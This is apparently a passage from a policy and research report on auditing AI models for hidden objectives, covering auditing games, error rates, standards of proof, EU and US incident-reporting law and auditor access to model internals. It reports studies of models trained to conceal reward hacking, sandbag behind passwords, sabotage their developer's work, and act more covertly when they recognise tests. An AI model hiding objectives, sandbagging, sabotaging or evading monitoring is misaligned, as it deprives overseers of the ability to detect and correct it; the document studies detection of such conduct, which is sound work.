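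Wu and colleagues also explain why two auditors may get very different scores for circuits of similar quality. A common score divides the circuit's effect by the full model's effect, then measures how far the result is from 1. If the model's effect is 0.8 and the circuit's is 0.6, the score is 0.25. If the model's effect is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, the score is 20. The difference between the two effects is 0.2 in both cases, so auditors should report that difference as well as the score.

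### Findings that are easier to repeat

Auditors should agree more easily on the effect of a component they have already named. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effects of individual edges in GPT-2 small and found that an edge's effect often varied between inputs by about half its average. If an auditor averages over 100 independent inputs, the uncertainty falls to about 0.5/√100, or 5% of the average effect. A second auditor using the same intervention on similar inputs should get nearly the same figure.

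Finding a circuit is harder because the method has to rank thousands of edges and keep those above a cut-off, so small errors can add or remove many edges. The fast approximation makes this worse because its scores often varied between inputs by more than their average.

None of these three studies measured agreement between simpler tools such as probes. A probe gives one reading instead of selecting from thousands of connections, so it may be more repeatable, but that needs testing. An auditor could apply the flip rate to probes by training them on different layers and datasets and counting how often they disagree about whether the model recognised a test.

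### Agreement without truth

A regulator could end the disagreement by fixing a single protocol. If it set all seven of Mahale's choices, including the random seed, everyone who ran the program would get the same circuit, and the flip rate would be zero even if the regulator had picked bad options. Similarly, auditors who all used single removals could all miss duplicate causes.

Agreement between auditors is better evidence when they made different choices, because a mistake that comes from one method is less likely to affect the others. But different methods can still share a weakness. All the search methods in Mahale's study use gradients to estimate the importance of edges, so they could all miss a backup that is inactive in the original run.

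A fixed protocol lets a regulator compare models, and it stops a developer from trying many analyses and filing the most flattering one. But someone still has to test the protocol on cases with a known answer, such as models in which researchers have planted a behaviour, because auditors who follow it could all name the same wrong component in, say, 30% of those cases. *Daubert* treats controlling standards and error rates as separate factors, and the draft note to Rule 707 likewise lists validation in similar circumstances separately from whether anyone can reproduce the output.

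## How confident a finding can be, and who must prove it

How sure an auditor needs to be depends on the decision the finding will support. If auditors who follow a protocol name the wrong component in 30% of test cases, their findings in similar cases are about 70% likely to be right. That level of confidence would be enough to win most civil lawsuits, but not to convict someone of a crime.

### Standards of proof and levels of assurance

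Courts have several standards of proof, and accountants have a separate scale for how much checking stands behind a report.

| Level | Typical use | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of probabilities | Most civil cases | The claim is more likely true than not |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Some American civil cases with more at stake, such as claims of fraud | The claim is much more likely true than not |
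| Beyond reasonable doubt | Criminal cases | No reasonable doubt remains |
| Limited assurance | Accountants' reviews | Enough checking to report that nothing suggested a serious error |
| Reasonable assurance | Full financial audits | Enough checking to state an opinion, with a low but not zero risk of being wrong |

A standard of proof reflects the cost of the two possible mistakes. Let F be the cost of accepting a false claim and R the cost of rejecting a true one. It makes sense to accept the claim when its probability is above

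F / (F + R)

If accepting a false claim is as bad as rejecting a true one, the threshold for accepting a claim is a 50% probability that it is true. If accepting a false claim is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90%. Courts generally avoid putting a number on "clear and convincing" or "beyond reasonable doubt", but a regulator can reason this way. Another week of testing does little harm if a suspicion turns out to be wrong, so a one-in-three chance of a hidden objective may justify it. Blocking a release does much more harm if the suspicion is wrong, so it needs better evidence.

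Accountants who give limited assurance usually conclude only that nothing came to their attention that suggested a serious error. An AI auditor could truthfully write the same about hidden objectives after chatting with a model for an afternoon. The statement is useful only to readers who know how likely the auditor was to find a hidden objective if the model had one.

### Tests with planted behaviours

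Researchers measure this with an auditing game, in which they train a behaviour into a model and ask auditors who don't know what it is to find it. The detection rate is the share of planted behaviours that the auditors find. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless models that they flag, so measuring it requires some models with nothing planted.

In a 2025 auditing game, Marks and colleagues trained a model to conceal an objective of reward hacking, which means getting good scores in training in ways the developers did not intend. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports that teams with interpretability tools did much better than the team without access to the training data. That comparison doesn't show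 how much of the advantage came from the tools and how much from the data. Three successes in four attempts are also compatible with a true success rate from about 19% to 99%. The game had no harmless models, so its results can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate.

In Anthropic's later *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), AI agents played the same game. A single agent won 13% of the time, often because it fixated on an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to winning. The researchers had also used this game to develop the agents, so the rates may not carry over to other models.

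AuditBench is a much larger test. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, from flattery to a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They made 56 models by training on either example conversations or invented documents describing the behaviour, then using one of two methods to train the model not to confess. The investigator, a small 2025 model called Claude Haiku 4.5, made 16 attempts per model with each set of tools. An attempt succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

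| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion with a helper: the model continues raw text instead of answering a user | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper: the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper: the investigator chooses the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Any of these techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
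| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper was another AI model that wrote many varied prompts. Honesty steering is the only technique in the table that needs access to the model's internals. It did worst because steered models often confessed to misbehaviour they hadn't engaged in, and the investigator followed these false leads.

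Results for the five internal tools depended on how the models were trained. On models trained on documents that had the weaker training against confessing, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, but there were exceptions. On one model biased against AI regulation, they raised the investigator's score from 1 win in 16 attempts to 8. Two of the techniques with a helper scored 15 on the same model.

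These figures are only detection rates, because every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) also included harmless models. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One team trained five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but had odd habits that the team added to mislead the auditors.

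After 160 person-hours, the auditing team had classified only one of the five models correctly. It had missed one sandbagging model and wrongly judged all three harmless ones to be sandbagging. Probes for deception correctly pointed to one of the sandbagging models, but the probes also reacted to habits such as overusing double negatives. The team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too. In the end, the team classified two of the five correctly.

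Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, got a much better result on an easier task. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and added two harmless models. A researcher working with an automated auditing agent identified all five within two hours. The researcher put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. The agent's summaries and average scores revealed only one of the saboteurs. The evidence against the other two was in individual transcripts.

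No game so far has included enough harmless models to establish a low false-alarm rate. An auditor who correctly clears two out of two harmless models could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 78%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The auditor would have to clear 29 harmless models without a mistake to show that the rate is below 10%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few models to estimate error rates.

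The games also test whether auditors can name a behaviour, which is easier to check than its internal cause. Researchers know which behaviour they planted but usually not which components produce it, so an auditor could name the behaviour correctly in every game and still attribute it to the wrong feature.

### From an error rate to a probability

Suppose an auditor tests 10,000 models, 5% of which have a hidden objective. Then 500 have the objective and 9,500 don't. The table shows what the auditor's results mean at different error rates.

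| | 95% detection, 1% false alarms | 95% detection, 10% false alarms | 30% detection, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with the objective, flagged | 475 | 475 | 150 |
| Harmless models, flagged | 95 | 950 | 95 |
| **Chance that a flagged model has the objective** | **83%** | **33%** | **61%** |
| Models with the objective, cleared | 25 | 25 | 350 |
| Harmless models, cleared | 9,405 | 8,550 | 9,405 |
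| **Chance that a cleared model has the objective** | **0.3%** | **0.3%** | **3.6%** |

If the test has a 1% false-alarm rate, a positive result makes a hidden objective more likely than not, but doesn't establish it beyond reasonable doubt. At a 10% false-alarm rate, two out of three flagged models have no hidden objective, even though the test finds 95% of hidden objectives. An auditor who reports only the detection rate therefore omits the false-alarm rate, which readers most need to judge a positive result.

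The same calculation is quicker with odds:

odds after a positive result = odds before it × (detection rate / false-alarm rate)

If a model has a 5% chance of having a hidden objective, the odds are 1 to 19. A positive result from a test with a 95% detection rate and a 10% false alarm rate multiplies those odds by 9.5, which gives 1 to 2, or 33%. If an incident has already raised the chance to 50%, the same result gives odds of 9.5 to 1, or about 90%. So a test that is too weak for screening every new model may be good enough for investigating an incident.

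Testing again with a different method can also help. A second positive result with the same error rates would raise the odds from 1-to-2 to almost 5-to-1, but only if the two tests' errors are unrelated. If double negatives cause false positives in both tests, the second result adds very little evidence.

The starting figure of 5% is an assumption, since nobody knows how common hidden objectives are. Auditors can avoid relying on it by publishing both error rates and letting readers apply their own starting estimate.

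### Why planted behaviours may mislead

In the last column of the table, an auditor who has measured 95% detection on planted behaviours finds only 30% of natural ones. Clearing a model then lowers the chance of a hidden objective only from 5% to 3.6%, but the auditor, relying on the 95% figure, would believe it had fallen to 0.3%.

Researchers give reasons why planted behaviours could be easier or harder to audit than those that develop during ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model, which may make planted behaviours easier to find. Taylor and colleagues think direct training might make sandbagging harder to detect than accidental sandbagging, because the model never has to reason about it in writing. But the abilities they locked behind a password may be easier to restore than abilities a model conceals for its own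 reasons.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on natural behaviours. The method trains a small share of a model's weights on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up faster than one that doesn't. The first test compared five models with planted behaviours to five controls. Ten prompting attacks did not distinguish the two groups, but training 5% of the weights did.

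Kane and colleagues then tried the method on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run. After they trained 5% of the adjustable weights, the model showed this behaviour at 64% of the level full training produced. Two behaviours that an earlier large search had not found in the model, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, stayed at 0%. The result is encouraging because nobody planted the false claims. But an auditor has to suspect a particular behaviour before using the method, and Kane and colleagues haven't tested it in a realistic audit.

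A planted behaviour may also be too weak for a fair test. Kane and colleagues tried their method on seven AuditBench models, which they selected by how clearly each one showed its planted behaviour. Researchers should check this before counting an auditor's failure to find a behaviour as a miss.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, raised doubts about detection when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was over how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment was. The assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour, and METR suspected that it had missed other, similar behaviours. METR also thought that the model's recognition of tests might have weakened the results.

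### Showing that something is absent

An auditor can use one clear transcript to show that a model can sabotage code. Showing that the model has no hidden objective is much harder, because the auditor needs a test that would probably have revealed one if it existed.

Seth and Sankarapu argued in May 2026 that tests of behaviour can't do this:

1. Laws and guidelines increasingly ask for evidence that a model lacks properties such as hidden objectives.
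2. Behavioural tests record only what the model does while someone is testing it.
3. A model that hides the property during tests leaves the same record as a model that never had it.
4. Passing the tests therefore doesn't show that the property is absent.

They accept that behavioural tests are often good enough for narrower claims, such as limits on bias or the presence of an ability.

The argument is sound for a model that hides the property perfectly. The test flags such a model no more often than a harmless one, so clearing it leaves the chance of a hidden objective at the original 5%. But not every model with a hidden objective will hide it that well. Suppose that 4% of models hide an objective imperfectly and 1% hide one perfectly, and that the test catches 95% of the imperfect hiders and wrongly flags 1% of harmless models. Clearing a model then lowers the chance of a hidden objective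 from 5% to about 1.2%. Most of the remaining risk comes from the perfect hiders, and further behavioural testing will not reduce that part.

Internal evidence could in principle reduce uncertainty about a model, because a model might behave perfectly and still have unusual activations. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues that caught 95–99% of deceptive responses with a 1% false alarm rate. These rates are for single responses, but an auditor usually wants to judge a whole model. If an honest model gives 100 responses and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, there is a 63% chance of at least one. The auditor therefore needs to set a threshold for the whole model and measure how often harmless models exceed it.

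A negative probe result is also weak evidence of absence if the model represents its objective in a way the probe wasn't trained to detect. Seth and Sankarapu consider this kind of problem the strongest objection to their proposal, because internal evidence might be as fragile as behavioural evidence while looking more scientific. In response, they would require three kinds of evidence together: a probe, an ablation or patching result, and a comparison from before and after safety training. An independent verifier would repeat all three and publish the outcome, even if the results failed to reproduce.

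They would set minimum scores in advance, including an AUROC of at least 0.95 for the probe. This means that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one at least 95% of the time. A probe that meets this standard may still not be useful. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 catches only half of the positive examples at a 1% false-alarm rate. It would be better to set limits on the false-alarm and miss rates directly.

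The proposal also doesn't quite match the argument for it. Developers would have to claim that a model reliably does something in a stated context, such as refusing detailed help with making biological weapons. An auditor who confirmed this would have shown that a safeguard was present, but not that the model had no hidden objectives.

Seth and Sankarapu cite four results to show that narrow internal evidence is already workable. Two of these, AuditBench and the study of overt saboteurs, give little support to that claim, because the best AuditBench tools did not use internals and the auditor of the saboteurs relied on transcripts. However, neither study tests the case that worries Seth and Sankarapu most, an objective that never affects behaviour during tests. Models in both studies displayed their behaviour when someone found the right prompt, so behavioural tools could detect it. Nobody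 has yet shown how well internal tools detect an objective that stays hidden throughout testing. For now, an auditor can report that particular internal and behavioural tests found nothing, along with the tests' error rates, but shouldn't write that a model has no hidden objective.

### The burden of proof in European product law

A case must be decided even when the evidence is unclear, so the party with the burden of proof loses if it can't prove its claim to the required standard.

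The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), its new Product Liability Directive, eases this burden for people harmed by defective products. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. An injured person must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. Articles 9 and 10 then help with the evidence:

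- If the claimant shows that the claim is plausible, the defendant must disclose the relevant evidence it has, within limits that protect trade secrets.
- If the defendant fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes the causal link.
- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that the defect or the causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.

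The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

The explanatory recitals of Directive 2024/2853 give an example of excessive difficulty in which a claimant could prove a causal link only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. They add that national courts often require a high degree of probability, and that insisting on it in such cases would undermine the right to compensation. The directive doesn't set a numerical threshold for "likely".

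The causal link in question is between the defect and the damage, so a claimant doesn't have to show which feature made a model act. Evidence about internals is more likely to come from a developer trying to rebut a presumption, perhaps by showing that the model behaves the same with a suspicious feature removed. A court should treat this result with caution, because another part of the model may have taken over the removed feature's role.

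The duty to disclose is also limited to evidence that the defendant already has. According to the recitals, it can include new documents that the defendant compiles from existing evidence, but they don't mention new experiments. A developer that never removed the feature and reran the model may therefore have no result to hand over, and this limit could discourage developers from testing. Missing logs are different, because the recitals state that a product without legally required logging should be presumed defective.

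The directive also leaves out many AI incidents. It compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, or the destruction or corruption of data they don't use for work. A company whose database an AI agent broke into would have to rely on other law. A separate AI Liability Directive was withdrawn, and Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed a member of the European Parliament about the gaps this left. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that lawmakers are split over bringing such rules back.

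### Doubts that a developer could have resolved

*The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) proposes a different way to deal with opaque systems. American legal tests of intent and causation depend on evidence about what people knew, planned and could foresee, which may not exist if nobody can work out why an AI system made a decision.

Bathaee rejects transparency rules because they would burden small companies and might amount to a ban on systems that nobody can make transparent. Bathaee also rejects strict liability, which holds a company liable without fault, because it is meant to encourage precautions and a company can't take precautions against results it can't foresee. The European directive uses strict liability anyway. Bathaee's objection to it seems too strong for AI agents, because a developer who can't predict a particular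 action can still restrict an agent's access and monitor its actions.

Bathaee proposes a sliding scale. When a person makes the decision with help from AI, courts can apply the usual tests largely unchanged. When the system acts autonomously, liability should depend on how transparent it is, what constraints its creators or users placed on it, and how carefully they monitored it.

Bathaee treats opacity mainly as a technical fact about a system. For an auditor today, opacity also depends on what the developer allows. Perhaps nobody knows how to find every backup for a feature, but a developer can let an auditor suppress the feature and rerun the model. If the developer refuses, the auditor is left with uncertainty that an ordinary experiment could have reduced.

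There is a good case for counting that kind of doubt against developers, because they control the model and can usually run the test more cheaply than anyone else. If refusing access protects developers from an adverse finding, those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to refuse. The European presumption of defectiveness follows similar reasoning, since the recitals describe it as an incentive to disclose evidence.

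But a refusal is not strong evidence that the model is dangerous. Suppose 5% of models have a hidden objective, and developers refuse access to 60% of those models and 20% of the rest. A refusal then raises the chance of a hidden objective to only about 14%. Developers may also refuse for legitimate reasons, such as protecting the model's weights from theft. If they offer a secure way to run the same test, the doubt should no longer count against them.

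It would also be unfair to hold a developer responsible for every gap in the science. If an auditor with full access still can't tell whether a feature represents deception or a wish to announce success, the developer hasn't withheld anything. A regulator might still block the release because the remaining risk is too high, without presuming anything about the developer's conduct.

Whoever has the burden of proof, the auditor shouldn't report a presumption as a finding. If a "deception" feature was active during an incident and the developer didn't let anyone test its role by suppressing it, the report should state both facts and say that the cause hasn't been established. A regulator can then require the developer to act as though the feature caused the incident until the developer permits the test.

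## What present rules ask for and what auditors may inspect

A regulator needs the legal power to make a developer allow a test, and an auditor needs enough access to run it. Present laws use causal language in several places, but nearly always about the link between an AI system and a harm. They contain much less about what inside a model caused its action, and outside evaluators rarely get the access needed to find out.

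### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under the definition in SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, an incident or malfunction is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these harms:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
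- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "indirectly" extends the definition to harms that pass through human decisions. If an AI system misreads a scan and a doctor who trusts it sends a sick patient home, the misreading has indirectly led to the resulting harm. The definition doesn't settle whether the misreading must also be a but-for cause. If the doctor would have sent the patient home anyway, the company could argue that the misreading didn't lead to the harm.

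Article 73 requires the system's provider, usually the company that developed it, to report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*. In any case, the provider must report within 15 days of learning about the incident, and sooner for some incidents, such as deaths.

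"Reasonable likelihood" lowers the standard of proof but doesn't change the causal link to be proved. The lower standard makes sense for an early warning, because little is lost if a report proves unnecessary. But the link is between the system and the harm, so a provider can report on time and fully comply without knowing why the system malfunctioned.

After reporting, the provider must investigate. Article 73 also forbids it to alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, unless it tells the authorities first. This rule shouldn't prevent an auditor from removing a component from a copy of the model, since the original stays intact. But a developer could destroy the evidence by retraining the model and deleting the old version.

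The European Commission (2025) drafted guidelines on these reports. It consulted on them from 26 September to 7 November 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). The draft doesn't cover incidents reported by providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable general models. Those providers report under a separate article.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

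The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, and the changes took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt (2026). They left Article 73's reporting duty unchanged but postponed the rules that define high-risk systems, so the duty has little to apply to until those rules take effect. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

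The amendments also gave new powers to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act for general-purpose models. With some exceptions, the Office now supervises AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, and it will receive reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems of this kind. It can order a company to give access to its system, explain it, and keep any data and documents needed to assess compliance. It can also appoint independent auditors to help.

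For causal evidence, the power to make companies keep data may be the most useful of these, because auditors need logs to replay an incident. The power to order access is broad but vague. The text doesn't mention activations or experiments, so a company might offer only a login to the ordinary product and argue that it has complied.

### Explanations, documentation and evaluations

Four other parts of the Act come closer to covering a model's internals. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the wording of Article 86, Annex IV and Article 92, which the amendments left unchanged.

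Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects them. The organisation must explain the role the system played and the main elements of the decision. A bank could answer that the system gave the applicant a low score, that an employee relied on the score, and that the main reasons were low income and existing debts. The article doesn't require anyone to test whether income and debts actually caused the low score, or to provide evidence about the system's internals.

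Annex IV lists what providers of high-risk systems must include in their technical documentation, such as the system's "general logic", the main design choices, what the system is designed to optimise, and the relevance of its different parameters. A provider can write all of this from design documents without running an experiment, even though it sounds like a request for a mechanism. If a provider used a circuit to describe the general logic, Mahale's results suggest that the description could depend heavily on the analyst's choices.

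Seth and Sankarapu find a similar weakness in Article 14, which requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interpret its output correctly. The Act sets no accuracy threshold and specifies no method of checking. A provider could satisfy Article 14 with a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an input that seem to have affected the output, even if the map misrepresents how the model works.

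Article 92 is the strongest of the Act's provisions on access. It lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model when the provider's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code."

This wording probably covers activations and experiments on them. But Article 92 gives the Commission a discretionary power, and it doesn't oblige any developer to collect internal evidence in advance.

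### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's duties for general-purpose models. The recitals of the 2026 amendments state that following such a code doesn't create a presumption that a company has complied with those duties.

Even so, the Code has the most demanding causal wording of these European rules. A developer who signs it agrees to report the chain of events that directly or indirectly led to a serious incident, and to provide a root cause analysis. This analysis must describe the outputs that led to the incident and "the factors that contributed to their generation", such as the inputs and any failures of safeguards.

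An internal state that made the model produce a harmful output is surely one of the factors that contributed to it. But the Code doesn't require evidence about internals here, so a developer could write an analysis that looks acceptable but covers only the inputs and safeguards. The Code also doesn't define "contributed", which raises the same difficulty that the government's lawyer faced in *Burrage*.

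The Code covers access in more detail. According to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), adequate access for a developer's own evaluators includes the model's written reasoning and, where appropriate, its activations and gradients. (A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to small changes inside the model.) For outside evaluators, the Code requires "appropriate" access but does not define the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that it may mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative.

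The Code also treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. A week may be enough to run existing tests, but probably not to find a component's backups and repeat an experiment with them frozen.

### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents", generally within 15 days. Most of the definition uses ordinary causal words, covering theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury, harm resulting from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. In *Burrage*, the Supreme Court read "results from" as but-for cause. A court might read SB 53's causal words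 the same way, although *Burrage* concerned a federal criminal statute.

The definition of catastrophic risk is looser. It covers a foreseeable risk that a model will "materially contribute to" more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in certain kinds of incident. Like "substantial factor", this phrase does not specify how large the contribution must be.

SB 53 also covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. It doesn't have to result in harm, so nobody has to prove that it caused any. Someone still has to decide whether the model was deceiving its developer or had made a mistake, but the developer can base that judgment entirely on behaviour.

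An incident report under SB 53 needs to give only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. It does not have to include a root cause or evidence about the model's internals.

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These duties don't include evidence about model internals either, and 72 hours would leave little time to gather any.

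Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026). An audit requirement doesn't by itself give auditors access to a model for experiments. If they only check whether a developer followed its own published framework, they could rely mostly on documents and interviews.

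### The case for white-box access

The argument for giving auditors access to a model's internals goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Casper, Ezell and colleagues. An auditor with black-box access can only query the model and read its outputs. There are so many possible prompts that the auditor can easily miss a rare failure, or a backdoor triggered only by one unusual phrase. White-box access also lets the auditor search for failures using gradients, examine activations and retrain the model.

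Developers worry that auditors could leak trade secrets or help someone steal the weights. Casper and colleagues answered that auditors can work through a controlled interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or work at the developer's offices under a confidentiality agreement. Charnock and colleagues agree that these safeguards can probably manage the risk, but acknowledge that setting them up takes staff time.

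Secure environments for this work are still immature. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used protected hardware so that neither side had to reveal its secrets. The trial involved only small systems that were not in production. Seth and Sankarapu think such hardware can already handle probes and smaller patching experiments on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but they consider full patching on models above 405 billion parameters not yet feasible.

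### Two scales of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels for testing dangerous capabilities before release. At AL1, evaluators can query the model, read its reasoning, and switch off some safety filters. AL2 adds output token probabilities, control over sampling, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data. Only AL3 includes full access to activations and gradients, with permission to change them.

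They match these levels to the Code's three meanings of "appropriate", so AL3 counts as "more innovative" and goes beyond the state of the art. They place it there because, as of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model. This reasonably describes practice at the time, but it would be a poor reason to keep access shallow, because developers decide what access evaluators get and could keep the state of the art from advancing by refusing more.

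Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels cover the whole company as well as its models. AAL-1 takes a few weeks, uses black-box access and costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000. AAL-2 takes months, adds output scores, samples of logs and interviews with staff, and costs $1 million or more. White-box access starts at AAL-3, where auditors stay for years and can examine anything that concerns them. At AAL-4, they assume the company may be actively deceiving them. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. These figures are all loose estimates.

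In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. For the near term, they recommended AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 for the most advanced. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 within reach. If developers followed these recommendations, auditors still could not remove a component and rerun the model themselves.

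Auditors could ask the developer to run a removal experiment. At AAL-2, they already repeat a sample of the developer's internal evaluations, and a removal experiment could be one of them. But the auditors would then depend on the developer having thought of the right experiment.

### Apollo Research's request

In May 2026, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, asked for more than this. Its main concern is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In one experiment with OpenAI's o3, deleting the model's written reasoning about being tested raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such reasoning lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

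This is a but-for test on the text of the model's reasoning, and the two results support each other. The test needs no access to activations, but it requires editing the model's reasoning, which ordinary black-box access doesn't allow. It also can't detect recognition that the model never puts into words. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, in which readings of the internals suggested unspoken recognition in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned it in 0.8%.

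Apollo Research therefore asks for these kinds of access:

- Evaluators should get the raw reasoning, fine-tuning, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and intermediate activations.
- If the developer steers its model to suppress recognition of tests, outside evaluators should be able to do the same.
- Outside evaluators should generally get whatever the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that they don't need it.

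Apollo Research would benefit from this access, but the request for equal treatment seems fair. If a developer's safety claim rests on a steering experiment, an outsider who can't repeat it has to take the claim on trust. Apollo Research is less convincing when it argues that training can suppress outputs more easily than activations. It offers no measurements, and a developer who trained against a probe might weaken the probe's signal too.

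### Which causal tests each level permits

The two scales and Apollo Research's request divide up access differently. The table arranges them by what an auditor could do to the model.

| What the auditor can do | Where it appears | What the auditor can test |
|---|---|---|
| Query the model and read its reasoning | AL1, AAL-1 | Whether changing the prompt changes the action |
| See token probabilities, control sampling or fine-tune | AL2, partly AAL-2 | How far a change in the prompt moves the score; how easily the model learns a suspected behaviour |
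| Read activations | Apollo Research's minimum | Whether a probe or feature detects a state during the action |
| Steer along directions the developer provides | Apollo Research's request | Whether suppressing those directions changes how often the action occurs |
| Read and change any activation | AL3, AAL-3, AAL-4 | Whether removing, freezing or swapping chosen components changes the action |

The first two kinds of access support but-for claims about inputs, such as the one peralice tested by adding one line. Neither supports a causal claim about a component. Reading activations adds only evidence that something was present.

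A steering interface lets the auditor intervene on the model, but only along directions the developer chooses. The auditor can't look for duplicates that the developer didn't include. The auditor also can't tell an effect specific to one direction from general disturbance unless the interface accepts random directions of the same size. Adding these would be a small change for a developer that had already built the interface.

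In principle, full access permits every test in the earlier sections. Moving from AAL-3 to AAL-4 makes the auditor more certain that the model under test is the one the company uses and that nobody has tampered with the logs, but it adds no new causal test. Full access to a model does not guarantee an answer about a particular incident, because the auditor also needs the log. Brundage and colleagues include detailed logs at AAL-3. Charnock and colleagues designed AL3 for testing before release, so it covers the developer's test transcripts but not records of later incidents.

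### Comparing 21 instruments with available access

Seth and Sankarapu compared 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks with the access that independent evaluators can get. They call the shortfall an "audit gap". For each instrument they estimated two things:

- A, the access that the evidence it accepts would require
- V, the deepest access that evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research routinely got under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025

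Both use a scale with five levels, from shallowest to deepest: querying the model, reading documents, grey-box access, white-box access and inspection by a state. A row is green if V is at least as deep as A. It is amber if V falls short but a secure access arrangement could close the gap, and red if closing the gap would require access that evaluators don't yet have at scale.

The full table has 16 amber rows and three red ones. The red rows are the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, SB 53, and SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed. The text mentions four red rows, apparently because it counts SB 1047 twice. Singapore's testing framework is part green and part amber, and a United Nations resolution has no colour.

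The colours don't follow from the stated rule. Seth and Sankarapu code both SB 53 and the AI Act's Article 55, which covers the most capable general models, as requiring queries and documents, yet SB 53 is red and Article 55 is amber. Guidelines from the US standards agency NIST require only queries. Evaluators routinely get these, so the NIST rows should be green, but they are also amber.

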